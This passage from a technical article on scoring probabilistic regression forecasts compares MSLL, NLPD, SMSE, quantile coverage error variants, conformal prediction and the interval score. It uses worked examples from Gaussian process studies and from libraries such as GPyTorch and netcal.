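On a given test set, MSLL is NLPD minus a constant, so both scores give the same ranking of models and the same differences between them. Reporting both therefore adds no information about how the models compare on that test set.

Subtracting the baseline's loss also leaves the faults of the log score in place. One faulty record can still decide a comparison. On the wine data, the mixture networks that put narrow spikes on the six grades would win by the same number of nats under MSLL as under NLPD.

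Standardising helps readers interpret a single score or compare scores across data sets, but it removes only the effect of the units, not the difficulty of the problem. If the inputs determine one target almost exactly, a good model might score −5 on it, while the best possible score on a very noisy target might be −0.1. An average over the two data sets would barely reflect how well the model handled the noisy one.

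### What the squared error already predicts

Rasmussen and Williams also report the standardised mean squared error (SMSE), which is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the test targets. Predicting the training mean for every test point gives an SMSE of about 1. The close relation between SMSE and MSLL gives a useful benchmark for MSLL.

Take a model that states the same Gaussian spread for every case, with a variance equal to its own mean squared error (MSE) on the test set. Its surprise term averages ½, so its NLPD is ½ ln(2π × MSE) + ½. If the test targets have the same mean and variance as the training targets, the trivial model's loss is ½ ln(2πs²) + ½. Subtracting gives

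MSLL = ½ ln(MSE/s²) = ½ ln(SMSE).

An SMSE of 0.5 corresponds to an MSLL of −0.35, an SMSE of 0.1 to −1.15 and an SMSE of 0.01 to −2.30. The temperature model's SMSE is 4/64, and half the log of that is the −1.39 found above.

Under these conditions, a Gaussian model with constant variance cannot score below the benchmark, because the best constant variance for it is its own mean squared error. If it scores above the benchmark, its stated standard deviation is too large or too small. A model can score below the benchmark only if its predictive distributions capture more about its errors than their average size. For example, they might be wider for harder cases, or have a shape that fits the errors better than a Gaussian does.

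The gain can be large. Suppose again that the correct standard deviation is 1 degree on half of all days and 0.25 degrees on the other half. A forecaster who states the right one each day beats the benchmark by 0.38 nats.

A score equal to the benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If the same forecaster stated 0.6 and 0.15 degrees, the overconfidence would raise the log loss by about 0.38 nats and the score would equal the benchmark. The forecaster would be overconfident every day, and neither SMSE nor MSLL would show it.

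### The robot arm

Rasmussen and Williams used both scores on data from a robot arm with seven joints. The task was to predict the torque at one joint from 21 inputs (the position, velocity and acceleration of each joint). There were 44,484 training cases and 4,449 test cases. The benchmark column below follows from their SMSE figures.

| Method | SMSE | ½ ln(SMSE) | MSLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.075 | −1.30 | −1.29 |
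| Rigid-body physics model | 0.104 | −1.13 | none |
| Locally weighted projection regression | 0.040 | −1.61 | none |
| Gaussian process regression | 0.011 | −2.25 | −2.25 |

Both reported MSLL values match the benchmark to within about 0.01. This is not surprising for linear regression, because Rasmussen and Williams estimated its noise level from its training errors. The match shows that its test errors were about the same size.

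A Gaussian process can predict a different variance for each input, but here that brought no visible gain over a well-chosen constant variance. The Gaussian process leads linear regression by 0.96 nats, and half the log ratio of their SMSEs, ½ ln(0.075/0.011), is also 0.96. Its more accurate means can therefore account for the whole lead, and a reader could have predicted the MSLL column from the SMSE column.

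The two methods without an MSLL returned only point predictions, but the benchmark shows what they could have scored with a single well-chosen variance. Locally weighted projection regression, which fits many small linear models, would have reached about −1.61.

### Two models with identical means

To see what MSLL can add to SMSE, we need models that make the same point predictions but predict different variances. The computation required for exact Gaussian process regression grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so people use approximations for the same robot arm's 44,484 cases. *Approximate Methods for GP Regression* (Williams, 2005) compares several of these approximations, two of which give identical predictive means.

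The mean of an exact Gaussian process is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training point. An approximation called subset of regressors keeps only m of the bumps and fits their weights to all the data. Far from the chosen points, every remaining bump may fade to zero, and the predicted variance of the function then also falls to zero, where it should be largest. The projected process approximation has the same mean but adds back the uncertainty that the m points leave unexplained, so its variance is never smaller than that of subset of regressors.

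Williams chose the points at random, repeated the experiment ten times, and gave both methods the same points and settings. He reports each score with a ± figure that he does not define. The benchmark is again computed from the SMSE.

| Points kept | SMSE of both | ½ ln(SMSE) | MSLL, subset of regressors | MSLL, projected process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0351 | −1.675 | −1.609 ± 0.098 | −1.658 ± 0.063 |
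| 512 | 0.0259 | −1.827 | −1.819 ± 0.036 | −1.751 ± 0.041 |
| 1,024 | 0.0193 | −1.974 | −1.973 ± 0.021 | −1.863 ± 0.042 |
| 2,048 | 0.0150 | −2.100 | −2.113 ± 0.019 | −1.971 ± 0.031 |
| 4,096 | 0.0110 | −2.255 | −2.247 ± 0.020 | −2.094 ± 0.023 |

At 4,096 points, subset of regressors scores 0.153 nats better than the projected process, a gap several times the ± figures. The two methods have identical means, so the whole gap comes from their variances. Increasing a variance raises the expected loss only if the new variance exceeds the expected squared error. The projected process never has a smaller variance than subset of regressors, yet it scores worse, so many of its variances must be too large. It scores 0.16 nats worse than the benchmark, the same loss that a constant standard deviation about 1.6 times too large would add.

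Subset of regressors wins in four rows out of five, which is awkward for theory. Williams calls the method "unattractive" because it is based on a degenerate Gaussian process, which can produce only combinations of the m bumps. Perhaps its false certainty far from the chosen points rarely mattered because few test cases lay there. Williams also took the settings for both methods, including the noise level, from a simpler model, and asked how the results would change if each method were tuned separately. The projected process might do better with its own settings.

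At 256 points the order reverses, and the projected process is ahead by 0.05. This difference is smaller than either ± figure, so it may be chance, though it would also fit the known flaw, since with only 256 chosen points, large regions have none nearby. Both methods used the same ten random subsets, so the differences between them on each subset would be more informative than two separate averages.

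The simpler model that supplied the settings is an exact Gaussian process that keeps m training cases and discards the rest. Its point predictions are much worse than those of the other two methods at the same m, but it beats the benchmark at every size, by 0.17 nats at 256 points and 0.07 at 4,096. This is probably because an exact Gaussian process is appropriately less certain in the gaps between its training cases, and a small subset leaves many gaps.

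The choice of score affects which method looks better. With 4,096 points, the simple model took about 101 seconds and scored an SMSE of 0.0200 and an MSLL of −2.02. Subset of regressors with 1,024 points took 80 seconds and scored 0.0193 and −1.97. For roughly the same computing time, subset of regressors is slightly better on squared error, but the simple model, which discards nine tenths of the data, is better on log loss.

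### Scoring cases together or one at a time

All of these scores treat each test case separately. A Gaussian process also predicts how its errors in different cases are correlated, so one can compute the joint density of all the test outcomes. Dividing the negative log of that density by the number of cases gives a joint loss per case, which equals the average pointwise loss only if the cases are independent under the model.

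For example, a model forecasts 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C for each of two neighbouring towns. Most of the uncertainty concerns a cold front that will reach either both towns or neither, so the model gives the two temperatures a correlation ρ of 0.9. With z-scores z₁ and z₂, the joint loss for the pair is

log(2πσ²) + ½ log(1 − ρ²) + (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (2(1 − ρ²)).

| Temperatures in the two towns | Pointwise loss per case | Joint loss per case |
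|---|---|---|
| 22 °C and 22 °C | 2.11 | 1.46 |
| 22 °C and 18 °C | 2.11 | 6.20 |

The pointwise loss is the same in both rows because each town's observed value is one standard deviation from its forecast. The joint loss is low when the towns' forecast errors have the same sign, as the model predicted, and much higher when they have opposite signs.

The right choice depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who only wants the temperature in their own town doesn't need the correlation, but an energy supplier forecasting the total heating demand of both towns needs it, because the sum of the two temperatures has a standard deviation of 3.9 °C with the correlation and 2.8 °C without it.

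Rasmussen and Williams define MSLL pointwise, and NLPD is also defined pointwise here. If a program instead computes NLPD from the joint density, the difference between the two scores is no longer the same for every model, so they can rank models differently even on a single test set.

### What GPyTorch reports

This happens in GPyTorch. Its documentation describes an NLPD function that takes a multivariate Gaussian over all the test points and divides the negative log density by the size of the test data, which is a joint loss. Its tutorial describes the MSLL function as an average over the points' "univariate" densities, which is a pointwise loss.

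GPyTorch's MSLL function does not always standardise, either. According to GPyTorch's documentation, the current version subtracts the trivial model's loss only if the user supplies the training targets, and otherwise returns the plain average log loss. As late as version 1.10, the function had no argument for the training targets, so it could not subtract the baseline that the definition requires. The tutorial also calls the function without the training targets.

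The tutorial's scores do not quite match either reading. It scores a Gaussian process on 51 test points from a noisy sine curve, before and after training. The last two columns below are estimates from the printed squared errors and noise variances, using the Gaussian formula and a trivial loss of about 1.11.

| | Printed MSE | Printed NLPD | Printed "MSLL" | Expected pointwise loss | Expected MSLL |
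|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.2 |
| After training | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.49 | −0.2 | −1.3 |

Before training, the model's noise variance is 0.693, so the width term is 0.74 and the surprise term is 0.20/(2 × 0.693), or 0.14. They sum to 0.88, but the printed value is 0.82. The mismatch after training is larger, and rounding can't explain it. A printed MSE of 0.04 means an actual value of at least 0.035, and with errors of that size no Gaussian forecast with constant variance can have an average log loss below −0.26. The trained model's variances should be close to constant, because its training points are evenly spaced over the range it is tested on.

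The cause of the difference is unknown. GPyTorch's *Releases* lists "Update MSLL in metrics.py" in version 1.9.1 and "Metrics fixes and cleanup" in version 1.11, but does not describe either change. The tutorial sets no random seed, so rerunning it would produce different data and slightly different scores.

More importantly, the printed numbers could mislead a reader. The untrained model is slightly better than the trivial one, but its score of 0.82 makes it seem much worse. With an SMSE of about 0.07, the trained model should come close to the benchmark of about −1.3, so its printed score of −0.49 makes it look poor.

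The tutorial for QPyTorch, a similar library that replaces the Gaussian with the q-exponential distribution, has a more extreme case. After training, it prints an NLPD of −0.29 and an "MSLL" of 13.94 for the same model and test points. A baseline of about 1 nat can't explain a gap of 14, so the two functions must use different densities.

There is a simple way to check any implementation of MSLL. Give it the trivial model's own forecasts, and it must return exactly zero.

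### When the baseline is too easy to beat

A good MSLL is less impressive if the trivial model describes the targets poorly. If a model predicts the correct distribution for every input, its expected lead over the trivial model equals the mutual information between inputs and target, which measures how informative the inputs are about the target, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the targets' overall distribution to the trivial Gaussian. A model can gain the divergence term without using the inputs.

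Incomes, prices and waiting times are usually skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. If the logarithm of house prices is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a model that predicts this skewed distribution for every house, whatever the inputs, gets an MSLL of −0.77. Its SMSE is 1 if it uses the distribution's mean as its point prediction. A Gaussian model with constant variance would have to explain 79% of the variance in prices to match that MSLL. An MSLL well below ½ ln(SMSE) may therefore mean only that the targets are skewed.

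The same thing happens when the test data have shifted. Let r be the variance of the test targets divided by that of the training targets, and let δ be the shift in their mean, measured in training standard deviations. The benchmark then becomes

½ ln(SMSE) + ½(ln r + 1 − r − δ²).

The added term is never positive, because ln r is at most r − 1, so a shift always makes the models look better relative to the trivial one. Suppose the training data are winter days with a mean of 5 °C, the test data are summer days with a mean of 17 °C, and the standard deviation is 4 °C in both. The shift is three standard deviations and the added term is −4.5. A model that predicts a mean of 17 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C for every summer day would have an SMSE of 1 and an MSLL of −4.5.

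For skewed targets, an analyst can use a better baseline that still ignores the inputs by estimating the whole distribution of the training targets, for example with kernels, as for forecasts made of samples, instead of fitting a Gaussian. If the model is correct, its lead over this baseline is close to the mutual information. However, the baseline's loss depends on the kernel width, and it can be very large for a test value outside the range of the training data, which again makes the model look better than it is. If target values repeat exactly, as in the wine data, narrow kernels give the baseline the same spike problem. Any score reported against this baseline should therefore include the kernel width.

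Using a density estimate as the baseline does not correct for a shift, and the baseline can still be too easy to beat when there is an obvious predictor. Noon temperatures, for instance, depend heavily on the time of year. If their standard deviation is 8 °C over the whole year but only 4 °C within a given month, a Gaussian forecast based on the calendar alone has an MSLL of −0.69. The temperature model's MSLL of −1.39 is therefore only 0.69 nats better than the calendar forecast's.

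## What does quantile coverage error count, and what does it leave out?

The temperature model's MSLL of −1.39 does not reveal whether its 95% intervals contain 95% of noon readings. Quantile coverage error (QCE) checks this by counting. For each test case i, one first finds the central interval at the nominal level p. For a Gaussian forecast and p = 0.95, it runs from lᵢ = μᵢ − 1.96σᵢ to uᵢ = μᵢ + 1.96σᵢ. The next step is to count the outcomes that fall inside their own intervals and divide by the number of cases n. The last step is to subtract the nominal level and drop the sign:

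QCE(p) = | (1/n) × Σ 1{lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ} − p |.

If 90 of 100 noon readings fall inside the interval, the coverage is 0.90 and the QCE is 0.05. QCE has no units, and lower is better.

GPyTorch's quantile coverage error function takes a Gaussian predictive distribution and the test outcomes. Its default level is 95, a percentage rather than a fraction. The documentation gives no formula, but a user can check which definition an installed version uses by testing it on one forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and one outcome of −3. If the function uses the central 95% interval, it will return 0.95, because the only outcome lies outside the interval. If it counts outcomes below the 95% quantile, it will return 0.05.

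The GPyTorch tutorial prints a QCE of 0.01 for its trained model on 51 test points. Either 48 or 49 points must have fallen inside the 95% interval, since no other count gives an error that rounds to 0.01. Coverage is slightly too low with 48 points and slightly too high with 49, but QCE doesn't distinguish the two because it is an absolute value. The tutorial's plot doesn't show exactly which it was either, because the shaded band is the mean plus or minus 2 standard deviations, a 95.4% interval.

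The test cases must not come from the training data. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) considers Gaussian processes that pass exactly through noise-free data. At a training point, such a model puts all its probability on the observed value, so coverage on the training data is 100% at every level, however bad the model's predictions are elsewhere.

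A correct forecast can also have a nonzero QCE when exact values recur. Suppose a correct rainfall forecast gives a 60% chance to exactly 0 mm. Its 2.5% quantile is 0, so its 95% interval runs from 0 to the 97.5% quantile and contains 97.5% of outcomes, which gives a QCE of 0.025. If the program counts only outcomes strictly between the two ends, it leaves out every dry day, and the QCE rises to 0.575. Pion and Vazquez avoid the problem by randomising the treatment of recurring values at the endpoints.

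### Similar names for different numbers

Papers and software libraries use several related measures, some of which share a name. Let c(p) be the share of outcomes inside the central intervals at level p, and u(q) the share at or below the predicted q quantiles.

The prediction interval coverage probability (PICP) is c(p). Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, describe it as one of the simplest and most common checks. Their printed formula mistakenly tests whether the prediction, rather than the outcome, lies in the interval, so code copied from it would return a PICP of 1 for every Gaussian model.

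Küppers and colleagues introduced a "quantile calibration error" in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022). An object detector predicts several numbers, such as the position and size of a box, so the measure uses a region instead of an interval. It scales the squared distance between prediction and outcome by the stated covariance and compares it with a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. For a single target, the scaled distance is the squared z-score and the 95% threshold is 3.84, or 1.96², which gives the same interval as before. For two targets, the region is an ellipse, and the error is not comparable with two separate QCEs. If the two errors are independent and each target has 95% coverage, both outcomes fall inside their own intervals only about 90% of the time.

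The 2022 paper sorts cases into bins by stated uncertainty and averages the gaps across the bins, because a single count over all cases would reflect only marginal calibration. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) defines the unbinned version as the marginal quantile calibration error (M-QCE). netcal, a software library for measuring calibration, provides both versions and calls the binned one C-QCE, for "conditional". Wibbeke and colleagues call the binned version "QCE". Gaps of opposite sign can cancel in M-QCE but not in C-QCE, so C-QCE is never lower on the same cases. It is safer to set the version explicitly in netcal, because the function's signature makes M-QCE the default but its parameter description lists C-QCE as the default.

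TorchUncertainty's *QuantileCalibrationError* averages the coverage gap over a grid of levels. Wibbeke and colleagues list the same idea under the name "expectation of coverage probability error". The "QCE" in the library fusionlab is one-sided, since it counts outcomes at or below a single quantile. The calibration score that Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018 is also one-sided, but it sums the squared gaps over several levels, so it grows with the number of levels.

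The last column below gives the value each measure would approach on a very large test set if the outcomes were Gaussian and the model predicted the correct means but half the correct standard deviations. The average uses TorchUncertainty's default grid, and the calibration score uses the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, each with a weight of 1.

| Measure | Formula | Value at half the correct σ |
|---|---|---|
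| PICP | c(0.95) | 0.67 |
| GPyTorch's QCE, and M-QCE for one target | ∣c(0.95) − 0.95∣ | 0.28 |
| C-QCE, with n_b cases in bin b | Σ (n_b/n) ∣c_b(0.95) − 0.95∣ | 0.28 |
| TorchUncertainty's average over m levels | (1/m) Σ ∣c(pⱼ) − pⱼ∣ | 0.21 |
| fusionlab's one-sided QCE | ∣u(0.95) − 0.95∣ | 0.16 |
| Kuleshov's calibration score | Σ wⱼ (u(pⱼ) − pⱼ)² | 0.11 |

A published PICP can be converted to GPyTorch's QCE by subtraction. For a single target, GPyTorch's QCE is comparable with M-QCE at the same level. Values of the other measures are comparable only with values of the same measure at the same levels and, for C-QCE, with the same bins. To interpret a "QCE of 0.05" in a paper, the reader needs to know which formula and level produced it.

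TorchUncertainty's code also departs from its own definition for some distributions. It counts an outcome as inside the interval if the density there is at least the density at the interval's lower end. For a Gaussian, or any symmetric distribution with a single peak, this selects the central interval. For an exponential distribution, whose density is highest at zero and falls steadily, it selects only the values below the lower end. Correct exponential forecasts would then have a measured coverage of 2.5% at the 95% level, and their average error over the default grid would be about 0.40 instead of 0.

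### Width, distance, side and level

QCE doesn't measure the width of the intervals, so it can't separate the ideal forecaster from the climatological one in the simulated weather. *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (2024) therefore adds a second check, the rank correlation between the width of each interval and the size of the error. Informative intervals should be narrow where the errors are small and wide where they are large. This check is useful only if some cases are harder to predict than others. If the noise is the same everywhere, a correct model's intervals all have the same width, so their width can't correlate with the error.

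QCE also doesn't measure how far outside the interval a reading falls. If the temperature model's 95% interval is 16.1 to 23.9 °C on each of 100 days and five readings fall outside it, the QCE is 0 whether those five are at 24 °C or at 44 °C.

The misses can also all lie on one side. The central interval contains the outcomes between two quantiles, so, apart from outcomes exactly at the lower end,

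c(0.95) = u(0.975) − u(0.025).

If both shares on the right are too low by the same amount, the errors cancel. Suppose the correct forecast for every day has mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, but the model states a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 2.7 °C. Its intervals run from 12.7 to 23.3 °C and contain 95% of the readings, so in the long run its QCE is 0, but about 5% of readings lie above the interval and only about 1 in 7,500 below it. A hospital that uses the upper limit to prepare for heat would see readings above it twice as often as the model stated.

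A bias in the mean can also lower coverage. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes coverage below the nominal level as a sign that the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. The intervals are too narrow for the model's actual errors, but the predicted spread may still match the noise exactly. If a model has the correct standard deviation but its mean is off by one standard deviation, its 95% intervals have a coverage of 83%. Widening the intervals would raise coverage, but correcting the mean would be better.

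Coverage at one level is weak evidence about coverage at others. Suppose the outcomes follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the model predicts a Gaussian whose standard deviation makes its 95% interval exactly right. The QCE at 95% is then 0, but the 50% intervals contain 61% of outcomes, and the 99.9% intervals miss about 1 outcome in 100 instead of the nominal 1 in 1,000. An engineer designing a flood barrier would need the 99.9% level to be accurate.

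### A ceiling on underconfidence

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so a 95% interval that is far too wide still has an error of at most 0.05. If the interval is too narrow, the error can reach 0.95. The table shows the long-run values for Gaussian outcomes and a model with correct means, where k is again the stated standard deviation divided by the correct one.

| Scale factor k | Outcomes inside 95% interval | QCE at 95% | Average gap over all levels |
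|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.3% | 0.277 | 0.205 |
| 0.84 | 90.0% | 0.050 | 0.055 |
| 1 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 0.050 | 0.205 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.050 | 0.494 |

A model whose standard deviations are 16% too small gets the same QCE as one whose standard deviations are a hundred times too large. In the temperature example, the second model's interval would run from about −370 to 410 °C, which includes temperatures below absolute zero.

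If a model's intervals at level p are too wide, the error can be at most 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a 99% interval and 0.5 for a 50% interval. The 50% interval is therefore more useful for checking whether a model is too cautious, because excess width can increase the error more there.

The last column of the table is the integrated absolute error, which Pion and Vazquez credit to Marrel and Iooss. It averages the absolute gap between nominal and actual coverage over all levels from 0 to 1. For Gaussian predictions with correct means and standard deviations k times the true ones, it equals |(2/π) arctan k − ½|. This is the same for k and 1/k, so doubling and halving the standard deviation both give 0.205. Averaging removes the asymmetry between the two errors, but the measure still depends only on coverage.

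### How a forecaster can beat the truth

QCE is not a proper scoring rule, as a single test case shows. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 0.05 if the outcome falls inside the interval and 0.95 if it falls outside. A forecaster who states the correct interval has an expected penalty of 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, but could reduce it to 0.05 by stating an unlimited interval.

Unlimited intervals always give 100% coverage, so a forecaster who uses them to reach a 95% target must also include some intervals that are certain to miss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a procedure that does this while ignoring the data. It returns the whole number line with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise, so every outcome has exactly a 95% chance of falling inside.

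A forecaster who knows the size of the test set can guarantee a QCE of 0 without randomising. With 100 cases, they can state the whole real line for 95 and the empty set for the other five. A forecaster who states the correct distributions does worse, with an expected QCE of 0.017 if the outcomes are independent, because the number of misses varies by chance around five. This difference shrinks towards zero as the test set grows.

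A forecaster can imitate this trick with Gaussian forecasts, so GPyTorch's function doesn't prevent it. On 95 of 100 days, the forecaster states a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of a million degrees. On the other five, the stated mean is a million degrees and the standard deviation is 1. None of these forecasts is useful, but together they get a QCE of zero.

### Conformal prediction

Nobody would publish such forecasts, but there is a respectable method that gives near-nominal coverage to almost any model, including one that has learned nothing. Conformal prediction sets the widths of intervals from errors the model has already made. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this for 95% intervals:

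1. Fit the model to part of the data and hold out the other n cases.
2. For each held-out case, compute the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the model's point prediction.
3. Sort these errors and take the one at rank 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it r.
4. For each new case, state the interval from ŷ − r to ŷ + r.

With 99 held-out cases, r is the 95th smallest error. If the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being at most r (slightly more if some errors are tied). With n held-out cases, the coverage is at least 95% and, without ties, exceeds 95% by at most 1/(n + 1). If n is less than 19, the required rank is greater than n and the interval must be unbounded.

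The argument holds for any model and any shape of noise. Suppose noon temperatures average 12 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and a broken program predicts −100 °C every day. The held-out errors are around 112 °C and r is about 125 °C, so the interval is always −225 to 25 °C, which contains about 95% of noon temperatures.

The guarantee requires the held-out days and the new days to be exchangeable, so it doesn't apply if the held-out days are in winter and the new days are in summer. It also holds only on average over possible held-out sets, and any particular set may give coverage somewhat above or below 95%.

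A variant allows the widths to differ between cases. The software library Fortuna starts from intervals a model has already produced and scores each held-out outcome by how far it falls outside its interval, with a negative score if it falls inside. It then takes a quantile of these scores and moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. This widens intervals that were too narrow or, if the quantile is negative, narrows intervals that were too wide.

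An example in MAPIE, a library for conformal prediction, shows how large the correction can be. A Gaussian process fitted to only 10 points produced 90% intervals that contained 30 of 90 test outcomes, or 33.3%. The example applies two conformal methods that leave out some of the training points in turn, instead of holding out a separate set. The first uses absolute errors, and its intervals contained 90.0% of the outcomes. The second, from *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, divides each error by the Gaussian process's predicted standard deviation, and its intervals contained 95.6%. The QCE at 90% fell from 0.567 to 0 with the first method and to 0.056 with the second.

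The plain version has the better QCE, but the difference amounts to just five test outcomes. The version with scaled errors can give narrow intervals near the training points and wide ones far from them, which QCE does not reward.

The guarantee covers the average over all cases, not each input separately, and no method can do much better without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that if a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input, for any data distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, then its set at each input has infinite length at least 95% of the time, which makes the method as uninformative as the procedure that returns either everything or nothing.

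A low QCE is therefore easy to obtain. Correcting the intervals takes only a few dozen held-out cases and a sort, even if the model's predictions carry no information about the target. A high QCE on a large test set is more informative, because it shows that the stated intervals are wrong and that nobody has applied this easy correction.

### The interval score

A score can penalise width as well as poor coverage, but an ad hoc penalty can create new loopholes. The coverage width-based criterion, which Khosravi and colleagues introduced in 2011, multiplies the average width of the intervals by 1 if their coverage (PICP) reaches the nominal level p, and by 1 + exp(−50 × (PICP − p)) otherwise. With 100 test cases and p = 0.95, going from 95 outcomes inside the intervals to 94 therefore multiplies the score by 2.65. Because the criterion multiplies the width, intervals of zero width get a perfect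 score of 0 even if they miss every outcome.

The interval score avoids both problems. For a central interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, it is

IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) × 1{y < l} + (2/α) × (y − u) × 1{y > u}.

Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the interval score as the sum of the interval's width, a penalty for outcomes below the interval and a penalty for outcomes above it. At the 95% level, α is 0.05, so each degree by which an outcome misses the interval adds 2/α = 40 degrees to the score. The temperature model's interval is 7.8 degrees wide. A reading of 23 °C falls inside it and gives a score of 7.8, while a reading of 26 °C falls above it and gives about 91.

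The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose the forecaster raises the upper end u by a small amount d. This widens the interval by d and, if the outcome y lies above u, reduces the penalty by (2/α) × d. The expected reduction is (2/α) × d × P(y > u), which is larger than d when P(y > u) is above α/2 and smaller when it is below. The best u therefore has probability α/2 above it, and by the same reasoning the best l has probability α/2 below it, so the best interval is the central interval that the forecaster believes in.

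Wibbeke and colleagues call the score strictly proper, which is correct for the two quantiles if they are unique. For a whole predictive distribution, the score is only proper, because distributions with the same two quantiles get the same score however much they differ elsewhere.

The 95% interval score has no ceiling, so a forecaster who states unbounded intervals gets an infinite score. For Gaussian outcomes and correct means, the expected score is 4.7 true standard deviations if the stated standard deviation is correct, 8.9 if it is half as large, 7.8 if it is twice as large and 392 if it is a hundred times as large.

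Bracher and colleagues applied the interval score to one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from the 2016/17 season in the United States. The SARIMA model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes, and the KCDE model's contained all of them. Their QCEs at 80% are therefore 0.08 and 0.20, the latter being the largest that overcoverage can produce at this level. Yet KCDE has the better interval score, because the two models' intervals had similar average widths and only SARIMA's were penalised for misses. KCDE's intervals were therefore more useful, even though their nominal level understated their reliability.

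Like QCE, the interval score covers only one level. The weighted interval score combines K central intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (K + ½).

With many evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS. In the influenza example, it averaged 0.25 percentage points for KCDE and 0.35 for SARIMA. Bracher and colleagues recommend it for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams as a median and 11 central intervals. NLPD can't be computed from forecasts in this format without extra assumptions, and the same is true of forecasts made of samples.

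Like CRPS, the interval score is in the units of the target, but at the 95% level it is more sensitive to one bad record. With 1,000 otherwise correct Gaussian forecasts, a single error of 20 standard deviations raises the mean interval score by about 15% and the mean CRPS by about 3%. The same record can change QCE by at most 0.001.

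## How can the measures rank the same models in opposite orders?

QCE and log loss can rank the same models in opposite orders even on an unlimited test set, where there is no sampling error. The simulated weather described earlier gives an example if we take the state of the atmosphere as the input X. The target is then Y = X + ε, where X and the noise ε are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With plenty of training data, the trivial model is the climatological forecast, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2.

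### Four forecasters

The ideal forecaster again predicts a Gaussian with mean X and standard deviation 1, and the climatological forecaster always predicts the trivial model's distribution. The overconfident and underconfident forecasters also use mean X, but with standard deviations of 0.9 and 2 respectively.

In the long run, the surprise term in a Gaussian forecaster's NLPD averages to the mean squared error divided by 2σ². The mean squared error is 1 for the three forecasters who use X and 2 for the climatological one. For the underconfident forecaster, the width term is 1.612 and the surprise term is 1/8, so its NLPD is 1.737. MSLL is NLPD minus the trivial model's 1.766. For QCE, the overconfident forecaster's 95% interval is X ± 1.76, which contains 92.2% of outcomes, and the underconfident forecaster's is X ± 3.92, which contains 99.99%.

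| Forecaster | Width term | Surprise term | NLPD | MSLL | QCE at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.919 | 0.500 | 1.419 | −0.347 | 0 |
| Overconfident (σ = 0.9) | 0.814 | 0.617 | 1.431 | −0.335 | 0.028 |
| Underconfident (σ = 2) | 1.612 | 0.125 | 1.737 | −0.028 | 0.050 |
| Climatological | 1.266 | 0.500 | 1.766 | 0 | 0 |

The rows are in order of log loss. On QCE, the climatological forecaster moves from last place to joint first.

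If we leave out the ideal forecaster and replace the overconfident one with a forecaster who uses X and states a standard deviation of 0.8, log loss and QCE rank the three forecasters in exactly opposite orders. The new forecaster has an NLPD of 1.477 and a QCE of 0.067. Log loss ranks the new forecaster first, the underconfident one second and the climatological one third.

### Where the reversals come from

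The climatological forecaster's log loss is 0.335 nats higher than the overconfident forecaster's. Ignoring X raises the loss by 0.347 nats, while stating standard deviations 10% too small raises it by only 0.012. The climatological forecaster's intervals are 5.5 units wide and the overconfident forecaster's are 3.5, but QCE measures only coverage, so it penalises the smaller fault and not the larger one.

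The underconfident forecaster also beats the climatological one on log loss, though only by 0.028 nats, even though its intervals are wider still, at 7.8 units. Its wider intervals add 0.347 nats to the log standard deviation term, but the squared-error term is 0.375 nats lower because its means are right. Any forecaster that uses X beats the climatological one on log loss as long as its stated standard deviation is between about 0.61 and 2.08. At the lower end of that range, QCE would be 0.18.

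The underconfident forecaster and the one who states 0.8 swap ranks because the two measures penalise excess width differently. Information can't explain the swap, since both forecasters know X and have the same means. Excess width can add at most 0.05 to QCE at the 95% level, but it can increase log loss without limit, as an extreme pair of scale factors shows.

| Scale factor k | 95% interval | Outcomes inside | QCE at 95% | Excess log loss (nats) | MSLL |
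|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | X ± 1.645 | 90% | 0.050 | 0.035 | −0.31 |
| 10 | X ± 19.6 | 100% | 0.050 | 1.81 | +1.46 |

The two forecasters have the same QCE. The second forecaster's error increases log loss about 50 times as much as the first's, and the second forecaster's MSLL is worse than the trivial model's. The first forecaster keeps nine tenths of the gain possible from knowing X.

Checking the 50% interval as well would show when intervals are too wide. At that level the underconfident forecaster has a QCE of 0.323 and the one who states 0.8 has 0.089, so QCE ranks this pair in the same order as log loss. The extra check would not penalise the climatological forecaster, whose QCE is 0 at every level.

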